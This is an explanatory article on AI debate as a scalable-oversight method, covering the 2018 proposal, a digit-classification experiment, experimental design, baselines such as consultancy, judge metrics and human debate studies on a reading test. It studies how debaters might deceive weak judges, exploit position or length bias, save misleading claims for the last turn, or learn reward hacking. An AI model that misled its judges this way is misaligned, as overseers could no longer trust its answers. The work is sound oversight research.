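# Testing AI Debate with Language Models: Does It Make Judges More Accurate?

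## What AI debate is and what a test of it must show

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems that know more, or reason better, than the people responsible for them. Two AI systems argue over a question, and a judge, who may be a person or a weaker AI model, decides which side is right. Developers can then use the verdict as a reward to train the systems to win, hoping that the surest way to win is to tell the truth. Irving, Christiano and Amodei proposed the idea at OpenAI in *AI safety via debate* (2018), when language models were still too weak to debate this way. Researchers have since tested it with human debaters, with language models and, more recently, with models trained to debate. Carro, Mester and colleagues describe the experimental results as mixed in *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026).

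### The supervision problem

Much of the training of language models relies on a person, or a model standing in for a person, to score answers. Training then makes high-scoring answers more common. This works as long as the scorer can tell a good answer from a bad one.

Irving and colleagues sort tasks by how hard that is. Some tasks a person can demonstrate, such as labelling a photograph, and a system can learn them by imitation. Others a person cannot perform but can recognise when they go well, such as making a simulated robot do a backflip. Beyond these lie tasks where the answer may contain a flaw too subtle for the person to notice. Researchers call the difficulty scalable oversight. Buhl, Pfau and colleagues (2025), in *An alignment safety case sketch based on debate*, define it as the problem of giving AI systems accurate feedback during training although human judges have limited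 skill and time. Kenton, Janzer and colleagues (2026), in *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*, give some current examples: summaries of long documents or of a coding agent's work, open-ended research, questions that turn on weighing one value against another. None of these comes with an answer key. (If one did, developers would train on the key and have no need of a judge.)

A weak scorer is more dangerous when used for training, because training reinforces whatever scores well. If the scorer rewards a confident tone, the system learns to sound confident. In debate, this failure is called judge hacking, which means winning the judge's approval by exploiting the judge's errors rather than by being right.

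An obvious remedy is to have a second AI system point out flaws in the first one's answer. But the criticism may itself be wrong in a way the person cannot see, so it needs to be criticised in turn, and so on. Irving and colleagues arrived at debate by continuing this process until it reaches a question the person can settle.

### The game

In its simplest form the game has five rules.

1. Both agents see a question.
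2. Each states an answer. The two answers may be the same.
3. The agents take turns making short statements, up to a limit.
4. The judge reads the exchange and picks a winner.
5. The game is zero-sum: one agent's win is the other's loss, and each tries to maximise its chance of winning.

Each agent picks its own answer, so neither has to defend one it would reject as false. The two agents can be copies of one model trained by self-play, the method that produced superhuman programs for Go and chess. As the model gets better at arguing, so does its opponent. To save human time, the 2018 proposal allowed a second model, trained to predict human verdicts, to judge most of the debates.

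A game that the same researchers built for human players shows how debate can narrow a dispute to something the judge can check. The judge must decide whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. The two debaters, Alice and Bob, can see the photograph and may say anything about it, true or false. Each may also reveal one pixel, which is the only evidence the judge can be sure is true. Alice truthfully says that the photograph shows a cat, and she marks a small, thin rectangle whose centre, she says, is the cat's green eye. Bob has claimed that it shows a dog, so he cannot accept that this is a cat's eye. He replies that the dog is playing in grass and that the green is a blade of it. Alice points out that a blade of grass would extend to the top or bottom of the rectangle, where there is no green. The dispute now depends on the colour of one spot, and Bob has no explanation left that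 fits. Alice reveals the pixel so that the judge, who could not have identified the animal unaided, can check whether the spot is green.

The exchange covers only a small part of what could be said about the photograph. Irving and colleagues describe all possible arguments and replies as a tree, far too large to show to anyone, and a single debate as one path through it. If both debaters are strong, each steers towards the path that suits it best, so the result is evidence about the whole tree. They compare this with watching Go, where an amateur who cannot assess a single professional move can still count the final score and infer who is probably the better player. A debater who changes its argument halfway has therefore lost. In their example about where to go on holiday, Alice proposes Alaska and Bob proposes Bali. If Alice then switches to Hawaii, she has conceded that Bali beats Alaska.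 The inference also depends on the debaters' skill. If Bob misses the best available reply, the result reflects his mistake, and the judge learns little about the question.

In informal play at OpenAI, the honest player usually won the cat-and-dog game. Irving and Askell (2019), in *AI Safety Needs Social Scientists*, were cautious about drawing conclusions from this, because people find it hard to invent a consistent lie quickly and an AI debater might not. A judge could expose a human liar just by asking both players to name as many details as they can in fifteen seconds.

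### What the theory promises

The proposal depends on one claim, that in this game "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie". Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim is true in a given setting is an empirical question, but they offer a mathematical analogy that shows how much a weak judge could gain if it were.

Replace the human judge with a simple algorithm, H, that runs in polynomial time, meaning that its number of steps grows no faster than some fixed power of the length of the question. Suppose first that a single powerful agent hands H an answer together with supporting evidence, and H checks it. This arrangement covers the class of problems called NP: those where a "yes" answer has a short proof that a computer can check quickly, as with a filled-in sudoku. Now add an opponent. Alice offers an argument x in answer to the question q, Bob offers a reply y, and Alice wins if

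∃x ∀y H(q, x, y) = 1,

that is, if some argument of hers survives every reply Bob could make. Each further round adds another "there is a move such that, for every answer to it". When the number of rounds can grow polynomially with the length of the question, debate with optimal play can decide any problem in PSPACE, the class of problems that a computer can solve with a polynomial amount of memory, however long it takes. PSPACE contains all of NP and, as complexity theorists believe, far more, including perfect play in a version of Go with a limit on the number of turns.

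Counting primes shows where the extra power comes from. Suppose Alice claims that there are seven primes below 16 (there are six). The judge, who can add and can test one number at a time, asks her to split the total. She says there are four below 8 and three from 8 to 15. Bob disputes the second count, so she splits it into one from 8 to 11 and two from 12 to 15. Bob again disputes the second count, and she says there is one in the pair 12 and 13 and one in the pair 14 and 15. Bob disputes the last pair, Alice names 15, and the judge notes that 15 is 3 times 5. Alice could have put the error elsewhere, but her subtotals have to add up to seven, so at each split at least one half is false and Bob can point to it. Doubling the range adds only one more split. A dispute over all the primes up to a trillion would take about forty splits and would still end with the judge testing a single number.

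The result assumes that both debaters play optimally and have unlimited computing power. Brown-Cohen, Irving and Piliouras (2023) note in *Scalable AI Safety via Doubly-Efficient Debate* that the honest side in the original framework may have to simulate an AI system for exponentially many steps, and they design protocols that avoid this. Buhl and colleagues still consider it unclear whether debate works for debaters with limited computing power, partly because of obfuscated arguments, which contain an error that neither debater can efficiently find.

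The judge may be slow but must never be wrong about the last small point. People often get small points wrong, and they tend to rate an argument by whether they already believe its conclusion. Irving and Askell suggest that debate may extend a judge's reasoning above some threshold of ability and magnify the judge's biases below it. They call this only an intuition, and nobody knew on which side of such a threshold people would fall.

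The claim about lying holds by construction in the prime-counting game, because a false total must contain a false part and Bob can compute which part it is. Nothing guarantees that it holds for a question such as whether to interview a job candidate, which is one of the 2018 examples. Irving and colleagues therefore present the theorem as an analogy and leave it to experiments to test whether the claim holds for such questions.

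### The experiment with digits

They ran one themselves on MNIST, a standard collection of images of handwritten digits. The judge was a small image classifier trained to recognise digits from only 6 pixels, or 4 in a second version, chosen at random from the non-black part of the image. It was not trained further during the debates. Two debaters saw the full image, and the experimenters assigned one to be honest and the other to lie. Each debater named a digit, then they took turns revealing one non-black pixel at a time. The winner was the debater whose digit the classifier rated as more likely after the last pixel was revealed.

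The debaters' moves came from a search program, not from learning. For each move, the program played out 10,000 continuations with full access to the judge, so the set-up approximates very skilled debaters. The liar had an advantage because it played a separate game for each of the nine wrong digits and won overall if it won any of them. In a variant that was easier for the liar, it did not have to name its digit in advance and won if the judge guessed any wrong digit.

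| Pixels shown | Judge's accuracy on random pixels | Honest side wins, liar names a digit first | Honest side wins, liar names no digit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 59.4% | 88.9% | 74.4% |
| 4 | 48.2% | 85.2% | 59.7% |

The gain is large, and much of it depends on making the liar commit to one false answer. *AI safety via debate* (2018), OpenAI's announcement of the paper, offers an intuition for the result: an image is likely to contain more pixels that convincingly show the truth than pixels that convincingly show a falsehood. The lies that succeeded tended to claim that the digit was an 8 or a 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to the rule that debaters could reveal only non-black pixels, which kept the honest debater from refuting an 8 by showing black where an 8 would be white.

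The experiment provided only limited evidence about arguments in language. A pixel is always true, whereas almost any sentence in a debate may be false, so the experiment left out the hardest part of the judge's work. The classifier also had no opinions for a debater to flatter. The debaters' only advantage over the judge was that they could see more, and Irving and colleagues acknowledge that this replaces "thinks better" with "knows more". Such an experiment has an information gap. An experiment has a capability gap when the judge and debaters see the same material but the debaters are more able. Success with an information gap may not carry over to a capability gap. Interviewed for Quanta Magazine's *Debate May Help AI Models Converge on Truth*, Irving asked of later work, "What is the dimension along which the debaters know more?"

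The baseline, in which the judge sees random pixels, is also weak. In a debate, a player who can see the digit and wants the judge to identify it correctly chooses half the pixels. Irving and colleagues did not report how accurate the judge would be with one adviser of unknown honesty and no opponent, so their figures do not isolate the effect of having an opponent.

### Three questions that a test may ask

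"Debate works" can mean several things, and experimenters have measured different ones.

Saying that debate works can mean that a judge decides more accurately after a debate than without one. To test this, the experimenter takes debaters as they are, picks questions whose answers the experimenter knows but the judge doesn't, and measures judge accuracy, the share of verdicts that are correct. The experimenter must also choose a baseline, such as the same judge's accuracy without help. Carro and colleagues ran a study of this kind with 507 people, and most published experiments are also of this kind.

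It can also mean that the judge keeps or increases this advantage as the debaters get better at winning. Irving and Askell explained why this needs a separate test. In an experiment with debaters picked at random, honesty might win even though practised debaters would learn to lie successfully. Skill might equally favour the honest side, if the truth leaves more good moves to find. Measuring at a single skill level cannot distinguish these cases, so the experimenter has to vary how hard the debaters have been optimising to win and measure how judge accuracy changes.

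Finally, it can mean that a model trained by debate gives better answers, which is the aim of the 2018 proposal. Irving and colleagues note that after training "it suffices to stop after step 2", the step at which the agents state their answers. A user of the finished system would ask a question and get an answer, with no opponent and no judge. In many recent experiments, a proposer offers an answer and a critic attacks it. The natural measure there is proposer accuracy, which is how often the proposer's answer is correct, regardless of what the judge decides. Kenton and colleagues state that they are interested in proposer accuracy and reward hacking (a model's learning to exploit errors in whatever scores it), rather than in raising judge accuracy.

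The verdict connects these because it is the reward. If verdicts carried no information about the truth, training on them could not push a model towards it. But a more accurate judge does not necessarily train a model better. A judge who is right 60% of the time and errs at random still favours true answers on average, which may be enough over many debates. One who is right 90% of the time may give worse training if the remaining errors follow a pattern, because the model will learn to exploit it. Verdicts could even get worse while answers improve. A critic might learn to bully the judge into rejecting sound answers, and the proposer might still do best by offering a correct one.

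A test on debaters that nobody has trained to win, usually ordinary language models instructed to argue, covers only part of the proposal. It shows what the reward signal is like at the start of training, which matters because training has little useful signal to learn from if debate doesn't help the judge at the outset. It can't show what the debaters would discover later. One danger Irving and colleagues list is a cycle in which both agents become honest, forget how to expose lies because they no longer meet any, and then lose to an agent that has gone back to lying. That cycle could appear only during training. An experiment that assigns one debater the wrong answer, as the digit game did, also can't show whether a model free to choose would have chosen the right one.

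Someone might want to use a live debate to help make a decision, with two models arguing while a doctor or an official listens. Judge accuracy is most of what matters for that use. But because this debate happens when the models are used rather than during training, evidence that it helps the listener is only indirect evidence for debate as a training method.

### Multi-agent debate

Multi-agent debate is a separate line of research with nearly the same name. Several copies of a language model answer a question, read one another's answers, revise their own, and repeat. In *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, Du, Li and colleagues (2023) found that three copies debating for two rounds reached 81.8% accuracy on arithmetic problems, compared with 67.0% for a single copy and 69.0% for a simple majority vote.

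Later work attributes more of the benefit to the voting. In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) had five copies of a small model answer questions from seven benchmarks. A majority vote taken before any discussion averaged 77% accuracy, compared with 74% for the best discussion format and 72% for a single copy. The vote was also more accurate with a second small model. They also prove that, in a simplified mathematical model where each agent updates its beliefs by counting its neighbours' answers, an agent's expected belief in the correct answer stays the same from one round to the next.

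None of this is evidence for or against the 2018 proposal. The copies in multi-agent debate work towards a common answer, so none gains from another's defeat, and they have no weaker judge to inform or mislead.

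## How to set up a debate experiment and measure the judge

Developers want to use debate on questions that nobody can check, but experiments need questions with known answers. Researchers therefore usually choose questions that somebody can answer and handicap the judge. The result depends on the kind of handicap and on seemingly minor choices, such as who picks the sides and who speaks last. The choice of baseline matters most, because debates that look successful against one baseline can look like wasted effort against another.

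### The gap between judge and debaters

The simplest way to handicap the judge is to withhold information. Many debate experiments use QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about stories of roughly 5,000 words, which the debaters read and the judge doesn't. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023) used science fiction so that judges could not rely on general knowledge. This worked, as judges put their odds between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates before reading any argument. Each debater could write 750 characters a turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation that the software marked as genuine, so the two debaters could show the judge at most 1.8% of an average story in each round.

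The certified quotations are essential. Khan, Hughes and colleagues (2024) point out in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* that without them, a debater defending the wrong answer could make up a different story in which that answer is true, and the judge could not find out. An experiment with this kind of information gap therefore tests debate together with a supply of evidence that the judge can trust, like the pixels in the digit game. The experimenter can control the gap precisely, but debate may then help simply by showing the judge passages from the story. Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) note in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that debate's advantage weakens when the judge can see the passage, and infer that some of the gain comes from retrieving evidence rather than from better checking.

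To create a capability gap, experimenters use a weaker model as the judge and give it the same information as the debaters. In *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, Kenton, Siegel and colleagues (2024) had Google's Gemini Pro 1.5 debate questions in mathematics, logic and science before four judges, ranging from the small Gemma 7B to Gemini Pro 1.5 itself. This is closer to the situation debate is meant for, but it is harder to set up well because the judge must be able to follow the arguments and still be weaker than the debaters. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues consider only the two judges between Gemma 7B and Gemini Pro 1.5 informative about oversight.

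Capability gaps also vary widely in size between experiments. In one pairing tested by Elasky and colleagues, the debater solves 62.5% of visual puzzles when working alone and the judge solves 12.5%. In another, the debater alone solves 73.7% of programming problems and the judge 65.2%. Even the larger gap may be a poor guide to how people would supervise a far more able system. In their 2026 training study, Kenton and colleagues warn that their judge and debaters have similar designs and training data, and that a gap between humans and superhuman AI may lead to different kinds of failure.

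The judge can also be a person who lacks expertise. Ajeya Cotra proposed a general design for this in 2021, called sandwiching because the model's ability at the chosen task lies between that of ordinary people and that of experts. *Measuring Progress on Scalable Oversight for Large Language Models* (Bowman, Hyun and colleagues, 2022) works out the design in detail and illustrates it with medical advice. A language model has been trained on more medical research than any one clinician has read, along with a great deal of nonsense. The question is whether people who have no medical training, and who can't consult a doctor or the medical literature, can get the model to give only sound advice.

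The procedure has two loops. In the inner loop, the non-experts keep working on the model until they are convinced it does the task well. The experts, who have stayed out until then, examine the result and compare it with a model aligned under their own supervision. In the outer loop, the researchers change the oversight technique and repeat the process. They want a technique that works on the first attempt, because with a superhuman system there would be no experts to catch the mistakes.

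Debate experiments usually simplify this design. Bowman and colleagues themselves had participants talk to a fixed model instead of training it, and used an answer key in place of the experts. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues also replaced the non-experts with weak models, while Michael and colleagues kept human judges but replaced the AI with people who had read the story. The more recent *Steering LLMs via Scalable Interactive Oversight* (2026) stays closer to the original design. Non-experts direct a model that builds software, and the researchers measure how far the result falls short of what expert supervision achieves.

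Researchers should measure whether their participants really are non-experts. Bowman and colleagues recruited five people for exam questions and five for QuALITY questions with a five-minute limit. One person in each group did far better alone than the other four (84% against 57% on the exam questions, 89% against 49% on QuALITY) and also beat the model's best result. Bowman and colleagues left both out of the analysis because a person who is better than the model doesn't need its help.

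### Who picks the sides

In most of the hidden-story experiments, the experimenter assigns the right answer to one debater and a wrong one to the other. A judge who guesses then scores 50% on average, which makes results easy to compare. But one debater has to argue for something it may consider false, and language models trained to be honest often do this badly. Khan and colleagues found that their models often conceded when assigned the wrong answer. They reduced the problem by rewriting the prompts and using the most tempting wrong answer available. Wrong answers are easier to reject when they are argued badly, so some of the judges' accuracy in such experiments may be due to the debaters' training.

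Assigning sides also means that the experimenter, rather than the model, chooses which wrong answers are defended. A strong model that chooses its own answers will mostly be wrong on hard questions, where a judge is also more likely to be wrong. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues approximated letting the model choose with what they call open debate. One debater, the protagonist, argues for the answer the model would give if asked directly, and the other must oppose it. They used existing transcripts rather than running new debates, and labelled as protagonist whichever side matched the model's own answer.

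Elasky and colleagues let both sides choose what to argue. A proposer writes its own answer, and a critic states whether it agrees. Both can win or both can lose, so unlike the 2018 game, this one is not zero-sum. If the critic endorses a wrong answer, the judge gets no warning. The advantage of this design is that the judge faces errors the stronger model really makes. The disadvantage is that the share of correct answers depends on the proposer instead of being fixed at 50%. If the proposer is right 80% of the time, a judge can score 80% by accepting every answer.

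### Turn order and the judge's habits

Debaters can speak simultaneously, each seeing only the earlier rounds, or one after the other. When they take turns, only the second speaker can answer the other's closing speech. Michael and colleagues used simultaneous openings followed by alternating turns. Their software held back each speech until both were ready, because debaters defending the wrong answer often took longer to write and a judge might have noticed.

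Kenton, Siegel and colleagues compared the two arrangements and found no significant difference in judge accuracy. But they didn't train their debaters to win. A trained debater might learn to save its most misleading claim for the last turn.

The order of the answers can matter too. Many language models have a position bias, a tendency to prefer the first or second answer regardless of the arguments. If the experimenter always lists the right answer first, a judge that always picks the first answer will score 100%. If the order is random, the same judge will score about 50%, no better than guessing.

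Khan and colleagues had their model judges read every debate twice, with the order swapped the second time. GPT-4-Turbo sometimes reversed its verdict after the swap while remaining more than 98% confident. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues found that judging both orders did not change average accuracy compared with randomising the order, and it requires twice as many judgements. Randomising therefore seems to be enough for measuring an average, but it doesn't remove the bias from any single verdict, which becomes a problem when the verdict is used as a reward.

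Judges may also favour longer speeches. GPT-4-Turbo rated debaters higher when they wrote more, so Khan and colleagues threw out debate speeches that ran far over or under a target of 100 words. They also gave a lone consultant twice each debater's word limit, so the judge could read up to 900 words in either condition. Otherwise debate might do better just because the judge had more to read. Michael and colleagues doubled their consultants' limits for the same reason.

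### How the debaters prepare

The simplest debater to set up is a general-purpose model with a prompt that explains how the debate works. Its skill depends on the prompt and on its training, which was probably not for debating, so a null result may only mean that the debaters argued poorly.

Best-of-N sampling adds some pressure to win. The model writes N versions of a speech, a scorer picks the most persuasive, and only that one enters the debate. The pressure on the judge depends largely on the scorer, and it differs between two studies that both call their method best-of-N. Khan and colleagues used up to 32 versions and a scorer that, like the judge, could not see the story, to simulate optimisation against the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues used four versions and let the debater model choose among its own speeches.

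A further step is to train the debaters on the judge's signal. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues note that the theoretical guarantees apply only to debaters that have converged in this training, and that experiments with prompted models are a proxy for it.

### What to compare debate with

The table lists the comparisons in use. The last two are ceilings, which debate can at best hope to approach.

| Comparison | What it provides | What debate's result beside it shows |
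|---|---|---|
| Direct answering | The judge alone with the question | Whether debate helps the judge at all |
| Assigned consultancy | One adviser, defending an answer picked at random | Whether an opponent protects the judge from an adviser with no regard for truth |
| Open consultancy | One adviser, defending the answer it prefers | Whether an opponent improves on ordinary advice |
| Double consultancy | Two advisers who never read each other's arguments | Whether the exchange matters, beyond hearing more advocacy |
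| Full access | The judge with the hidden text | How much of the missing information debate fails to restore |
| Training on true answers | A model rewarded from the answer key | How much a model loses by learning from a judge |

Direct answering is the most important baseline for deciding whether debate is worth the trouble. It also shows whether the judge already knows the answers, as a model judge might if the stories were in its training data. The comparison may be slightly unfair to debate. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues suspect that fine-tuning has prepared their judges to answer questions rather than weigh arguments.

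In proposer-critic experiments, direct answering tests whether the judge can solve the task from scratch, not whether it can assess a solution. Elasky and colleagues therefore add a condition in which the judge sees the proposer's answer with no argument for or against it. This condition is the closest equivalent to simply asking a model to score an answer.

Double consultancy comes in more than one form. In one, two advisers defend opposite answers and the judge reads them side by side. For prompted models, this is indistinguishable from a debate with one simultaneous round, so any benefit of rebuttal can only appear with more rounds. Elasky and colleagues use the name for two independent consultants who each make a case, which controls for the extra computing that debate needs.

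The accuracy ceiling for a judge with full access is below 100%, since some questions are ambiguous and some official answers are wrong. Michael and colleagues asked their debaters to rate the official answers and estimated the highest achievable accuracy at about 92.5%. For training experiments, the ceiling is the performance of the same model trained with rewards from the true answers. Kenton and colleagues call this the RLVR (reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards) roofline.

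### Is assigned consultancy too easy to beat?

Assigned consultancy has been the usual baseline for debate since Michael and colleagues introduced it. Fabien Roger (2024), in *Open consultancy*, argued that it is the wrong baseline. An adviser who has to defend a falsehood half the time is a much worse source than one who can choose which answer to defend, and no one who wanted an answer would consult an adviser that way.

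The difference can be large, as a made-up example shows. Suppose a judge who hears a single adviser ends up 90% convinced when the adviser defends the truth and 80% convinced when it defends a falsehood. If the adviser's side is assigned, the judge believes it every time and is right half the time. Now suppose the adviser picks its side and is trained to be as convincing as possible. It will always pick the truth, because the judge finds the truth more convincing, so accuracy rises from 50% to 100% with the same judge and the same arguments.

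Roger states the condition in general terms. Let c_c be how convincing the expert can be for the correct answer, and c_i how convincing it can be for the incorrect one. If the expert knows both numbers, open consultancy yields the correct answer exactly when

c_c > c_i.

In assigned consultancy, the judge can do better than chance only if the same condition holds. To be right every time, the judge must also be able to tell when an argument is no better than one for a false answer would be.

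Roger argued that open consultancy could sometimes beat debate too. In one of his models, convincingness varies randomly from question to question: c_c and c_i are normally distributed with means ε and −ε, and both have a standard deviation σ much larger than ε. In a debate, the more convincing side wins, and noise mostly determines which side that is. If ε is a tenth of σ, the true side wins about 56% of the time. In open consultancy, an adviser that can't predict the noise does best by always choosing the side that is more convincing on average, which is the true one. Roger gave a 70% probability that open consultancy, after suitable training, would beat both assigned consultancy and debate on QuALITY.

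One defense of assigned consultancy is that Michael and colleagues designed it as a worst case of reinforcement learning from human feedback, the standard method of training a model on people's approval. If people can't tell true answers from false ones, this training teaches the model to sound truthful. The model may then end up as ready to defend a falsehood as a truth, like the adviser in assigned consultancy, who argues for whichever answer it is given.

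The other reply came from one of the experimenters in the discussion below *Open consultancy*, who said that if an adviser is right 90% of the time, a judge can score 90% by deferring to it, without supervising anything. Starting both methods at 50% makes it easier to see how much the judge learns from each. The same experimenter said that nobody intended to use assigned consultancy in practice, and that open consultancy should be compared with open debate. A debater trained on verdicts would also learn to choose the side it expects to win with, so it would average out the noise in the same way. Roger agreed, and accepted assigned consultancy as a debugging baseline for people trying to make debate work.

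Akbir Khan objected to the assumption in Roger's model that an argument is equally convincing whether or not anyone answers it. A judge might find a case for √3 being rational plausible, and a case for its being irrational plausible too, and notice the problem only on seeing them together. With a single adviser, Khan saw no reason to expect that c_c exceeds c_i. Where it doesn't, an open adviser can pick the falsehood every time. Roger conceded that debate would probably work better for very capable AIs, since arguments often need to interact, but thought that only experiments could show when this begins to matter.

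Roger's objection holds for a developer deciding what to use, because debate has to beat the best simple alternative and assigned consultancy isn't the best one. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues concede that it is likely a weak baseline for this reason. A gullible judge can also make it weak. Julian Michael says in the talk *Empirical Progress on Debate* that the model judge in one experiment believed the consultant about 90% of the time. A judge that does so regardless of the truth scores 90% when the consultant is right and 10% when it is wrong, or 50% on average. Part of debate's lead over such a baseline comes from the judge's gullibility, and would shrink with a more skeptical judge.

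Open consultancy can be scored by the adviser's answer or by the judge's verdict. Roger would train the adviser and then use its answer without asking the judge. Kenton, Siegel and colleagues score the judge's verdict because, as they explained in the Alignment Forum discussion of *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*, they wanted to know what feedback an adviser would get in training. These measures are again proposer accuracy and judge accuracy, which can differ widely. In their hidden-text tasks, the adviser picked the right answer 88% of the time, so a judge who always believed it would score 88%. Nobody had trained that adviser to be convincing, so the experiment also doesn't test Roger's prediction.

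### What accuracy hides

Accuracy is a good measure of a judge when exactly one of two answers is right and their order is random, because no fixed habit, such as always picking the first answer, gets a judge above 50%. For consultancy with assigned sides, Khan and colleagues average the judge's accuracy with a truthful adviser and with a lying one, so a judge who always trusts the adviser also scores 50%.

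Trouble starts when the judge has to accept or reject a proposer's answer and most of the answers are right. Four counts describe everything the judge does: right answers accepted (TP, for true positives), wrong answers accepted (FP, false positives), wrong answers rejected (TN, true negatives) and right answers rejected (FN, false negatives). Then

accuracy = (TP + TN) / (TP + TN + FP + FN).

The F1 score measures how well the judge handles one class of answer. It falls both when the judge misses members of the class and when it puts others in by mistake. Macro-F1 is the plain average over the two classes, so the rarer class counts as much as the common one:

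F1 for right answers = 2TP / (2TP + FP + FN)

F1 for wrong answers = 2TN / (2TN + FP + FN)

macro-F1 = (F1 for right answers + F1 for wrong answers) / 2.

The Matthews correlation is the ordinary correlation coefficient between verdict and truth, each coded as 0 or 1. It is 1 for a perfect judge, 0 for a judge whose verdicts are unrelated to the truth, and −1 for one who is always wrong:

correlation = (TP × TN − FP × FN) / √[(TP + FP)(TP + FN)(TN + FP)(TN + FN)].

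Suppose 80 of 100 answers are right. A credulous judge accepts all 100. A discerning judge accepts 70 of the 80 right answers and rejects 15 of the 20 wrong ones. A strict judge also rejects 15 of the wrong answers but accepts only 60 of the right ones.

| | Credulous | Discerning | Strict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right answers accepted (TP) | 80 | 70 | 60 |
| Right answers rejected (FN) | 0 | 10 | 20 |
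| Wrong answers rejected (TN) | 0 | 15 | 15 |
| Wrong answers accepted (FP) | 20 | 5 | 5 |
| Accuracy | 80% | 85% | 75% |
| Macro-F1 | 0.44 | 0.785 | 0.69 |
| Matthews correlation | 0 | 0.58 | 0.42 |

The credulous judge's F1 is 160/180, or 0.89, for right answers and 0 for wrong ones, which averages to 0.44. The discerning judge's F1 is 140/155, or 0.90, for right answers and 30/45, or 0.67, for wrong ones, which averages to 0.785. The discerning judge's correlation is (70 × 15 − 5 × 10) / √(75 × 80 × 20 × 25), which is 1,000 / 1,732, or 0.58. For the credulous judge, the formula gives 0/0, which statisticians treat as 0 by convention.

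The credulous judge's accuracy is 80%, only five points below the discerning judge's and five points above the strict judge's. But the credulous judge accepts every answer, so its accuracy is simply the proposer's. It is useless as a source of reward because right and wrong answers get the same reward. The strict judge accepts 75% of right answers and 25% of wrong ones, so a proposer that learns from it has a reason to be right. Accuracy wrongly ranks the credulous judge above the strict one, while the other measures rank them correctly.

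Consultancy makes judges more inclined to agree, so Elasky and colleagues chose macro-F1 over accuracy. A judge that defaults to one verdict could score well on accuracy, and a change in how often the judge defaults would look like a change in its ability to tell correct answers from incorrect ones.

Macro-F1 and correlation also depend on how often the proposer is right. If the proposer's accuracy falls to 50% while the discerning judge still accepts 87.5% of right answers and rejects 75% of wrong ones, the judge's macro-F1 rises from 0.785 to 0.81 and its correlation from 0.58 to 0.63. The proposer's accuracy changes throughout training, so the safest practice is to report the acceptance rates for right and wrong answers separately, alongside whichever single score the experimenter prefers.

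### Confidence, and the distance to the ceiling

Many experiments ask the judge for a probability as well as a verdict. A judge is calibrated if, among the verdicts it gives with 70% confidence, about 70% are right. This matters because a developer can set aside doubtful verdicts only if the judge's confidence shows which ones are likely to be wrong.

The usual measure is the expected calibration error. The experimenter sorts verdicts into bins by confidence (Michael and colleagues use bins ten points wide), takes the difference between average confidence and actual accuracy in each bin, and averages the differences, weighting each bin by its size:

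ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |accuracy_b − confidence_b|,

where n_b is the number of verdicts in bin b and N the total. If a judge gives 40 verdicts at 90% confidence and gets 75% of them right, and 60 verdicts at 60% confidence and gets 65% right, its error is 0.4 × 0.15 + 0.6 × 0.05 = 0.09.

A judge can have a low calibration error without being useful. If each question has two answers that are equally likely to be correct, a judge who always answers "50%" is perfectly calibrated but has learned nothing from the debates. Michael and colleagues suspect that something like this explains the good calibration they measured in debates between AI systems, where judges often stayed between 50% and 60%.

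The Brier score, which Khan and colleagues report, penalises vagueness as well as overconfidence. It is the average of (p − y)², where p is the probability the judge gives to an answer and y is 1 if that answer is right and 0 if it isn't. Lower scores are better, and a judge who always answers 50% scores 0.25.

Michael and colleagues ranked their judges by a logarithmic score instead:

S = log₂(p) − 0.05t,

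where p is the probability the judge finally gave to the correct answer and t is the number of times the judge asked for another round. A judge who says 50% at once scores −1. One who says 90% scores −0.15 if right and −3.3 if wrong. Under this rule, honesty is the best policy: a judge who is really 80% sure expects −0.72 from saying so and −1.34 from claiming 99%. The charge for extra rounds has a purpose too, since in an endless debate the debaters could quote the entire story and the gap would be gone.

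Performance gap recovered expresses a result as a share of the distance between floor and ceiling. In Khan and colleagues' version the floor is direct answering and the ceiling is the judge with the full text:

PGR = (accuracy with debate − accuracy alone) / (accuracy with full text − accuracy alone).

If a judge scores 50% alone, 74% after a debate and 90% with the text, debate has recovered 24 of the 40 points between the judge's scores alone and with the text, or 60%. This percentage lets experimenters compare judges whose scores alone differ. It becomes unreliable when the scores alone and with the text are close. If a judge scores 80% alone and 84% with the text, a two-point error in the score after debate changes the result by 50 percentage points. When the judge and debaters see the same material, the judge already has the text, so the experimenter has to choose another upper score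 for the formula, such as that of a stronger model.

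## People debating over a passage the judge cannot read

Before language models could argue well enough to be worth testing, a group at New York University ran debate experiments with people in every role. The first two experiments found no benefit from debate, but the third did find one. Later experiments with models took much of their design from the third.

### The reading test

All three use questions from *QuALITY*, the group's own reading test. Pang, Parrish and colleagues (2021) collected the 6,737 four-option questions, which cover 381 stories and articles, most of them science fiction from the 1950s to the 1970s. The question writers read each piece in full before writing about it. Five people tried each question with 45 seconds to skim or search the text, and others answered after reading the whole piece with no time limit. A question counts as hard if most of the hurried readers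 got it wrong and the careful readers agreed on an answer. About half the questions are hard. Three new readers took their time over a sample of the hard questions, and their majority vote matched the official answer 89.1% of the time.

Picking the option that shares the most words with the text is correct 26.6% of the time, hardly better than chance. Many questions are about why something happened or how a character feels about the rest of the crew, and the evidence may be in several places.

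This setup suits a debate experiment because researchers can create a new knowledge gap between debaters and judge with each story, without hiring experts such as doctors or physicists. They keep two of the four answer options, the right one and a wrong one that had tempted earlier readers.

### Two null results

In the first experiment, each side made a single argument. For *Single-Turn Debate Does Not Help Humans Answer Hard Reading-Comprehension Questions* (2022), Parrish, Trivedi and colleagues hired 14 experienced freelance writers to argue for an assigned answer in at most 500 characters, supported by one to three quotations. Writers earned a bonus whenever a judge chose their answer. The bonus was five times larger if the answer was wrong, because wrong answers are harder to defend.

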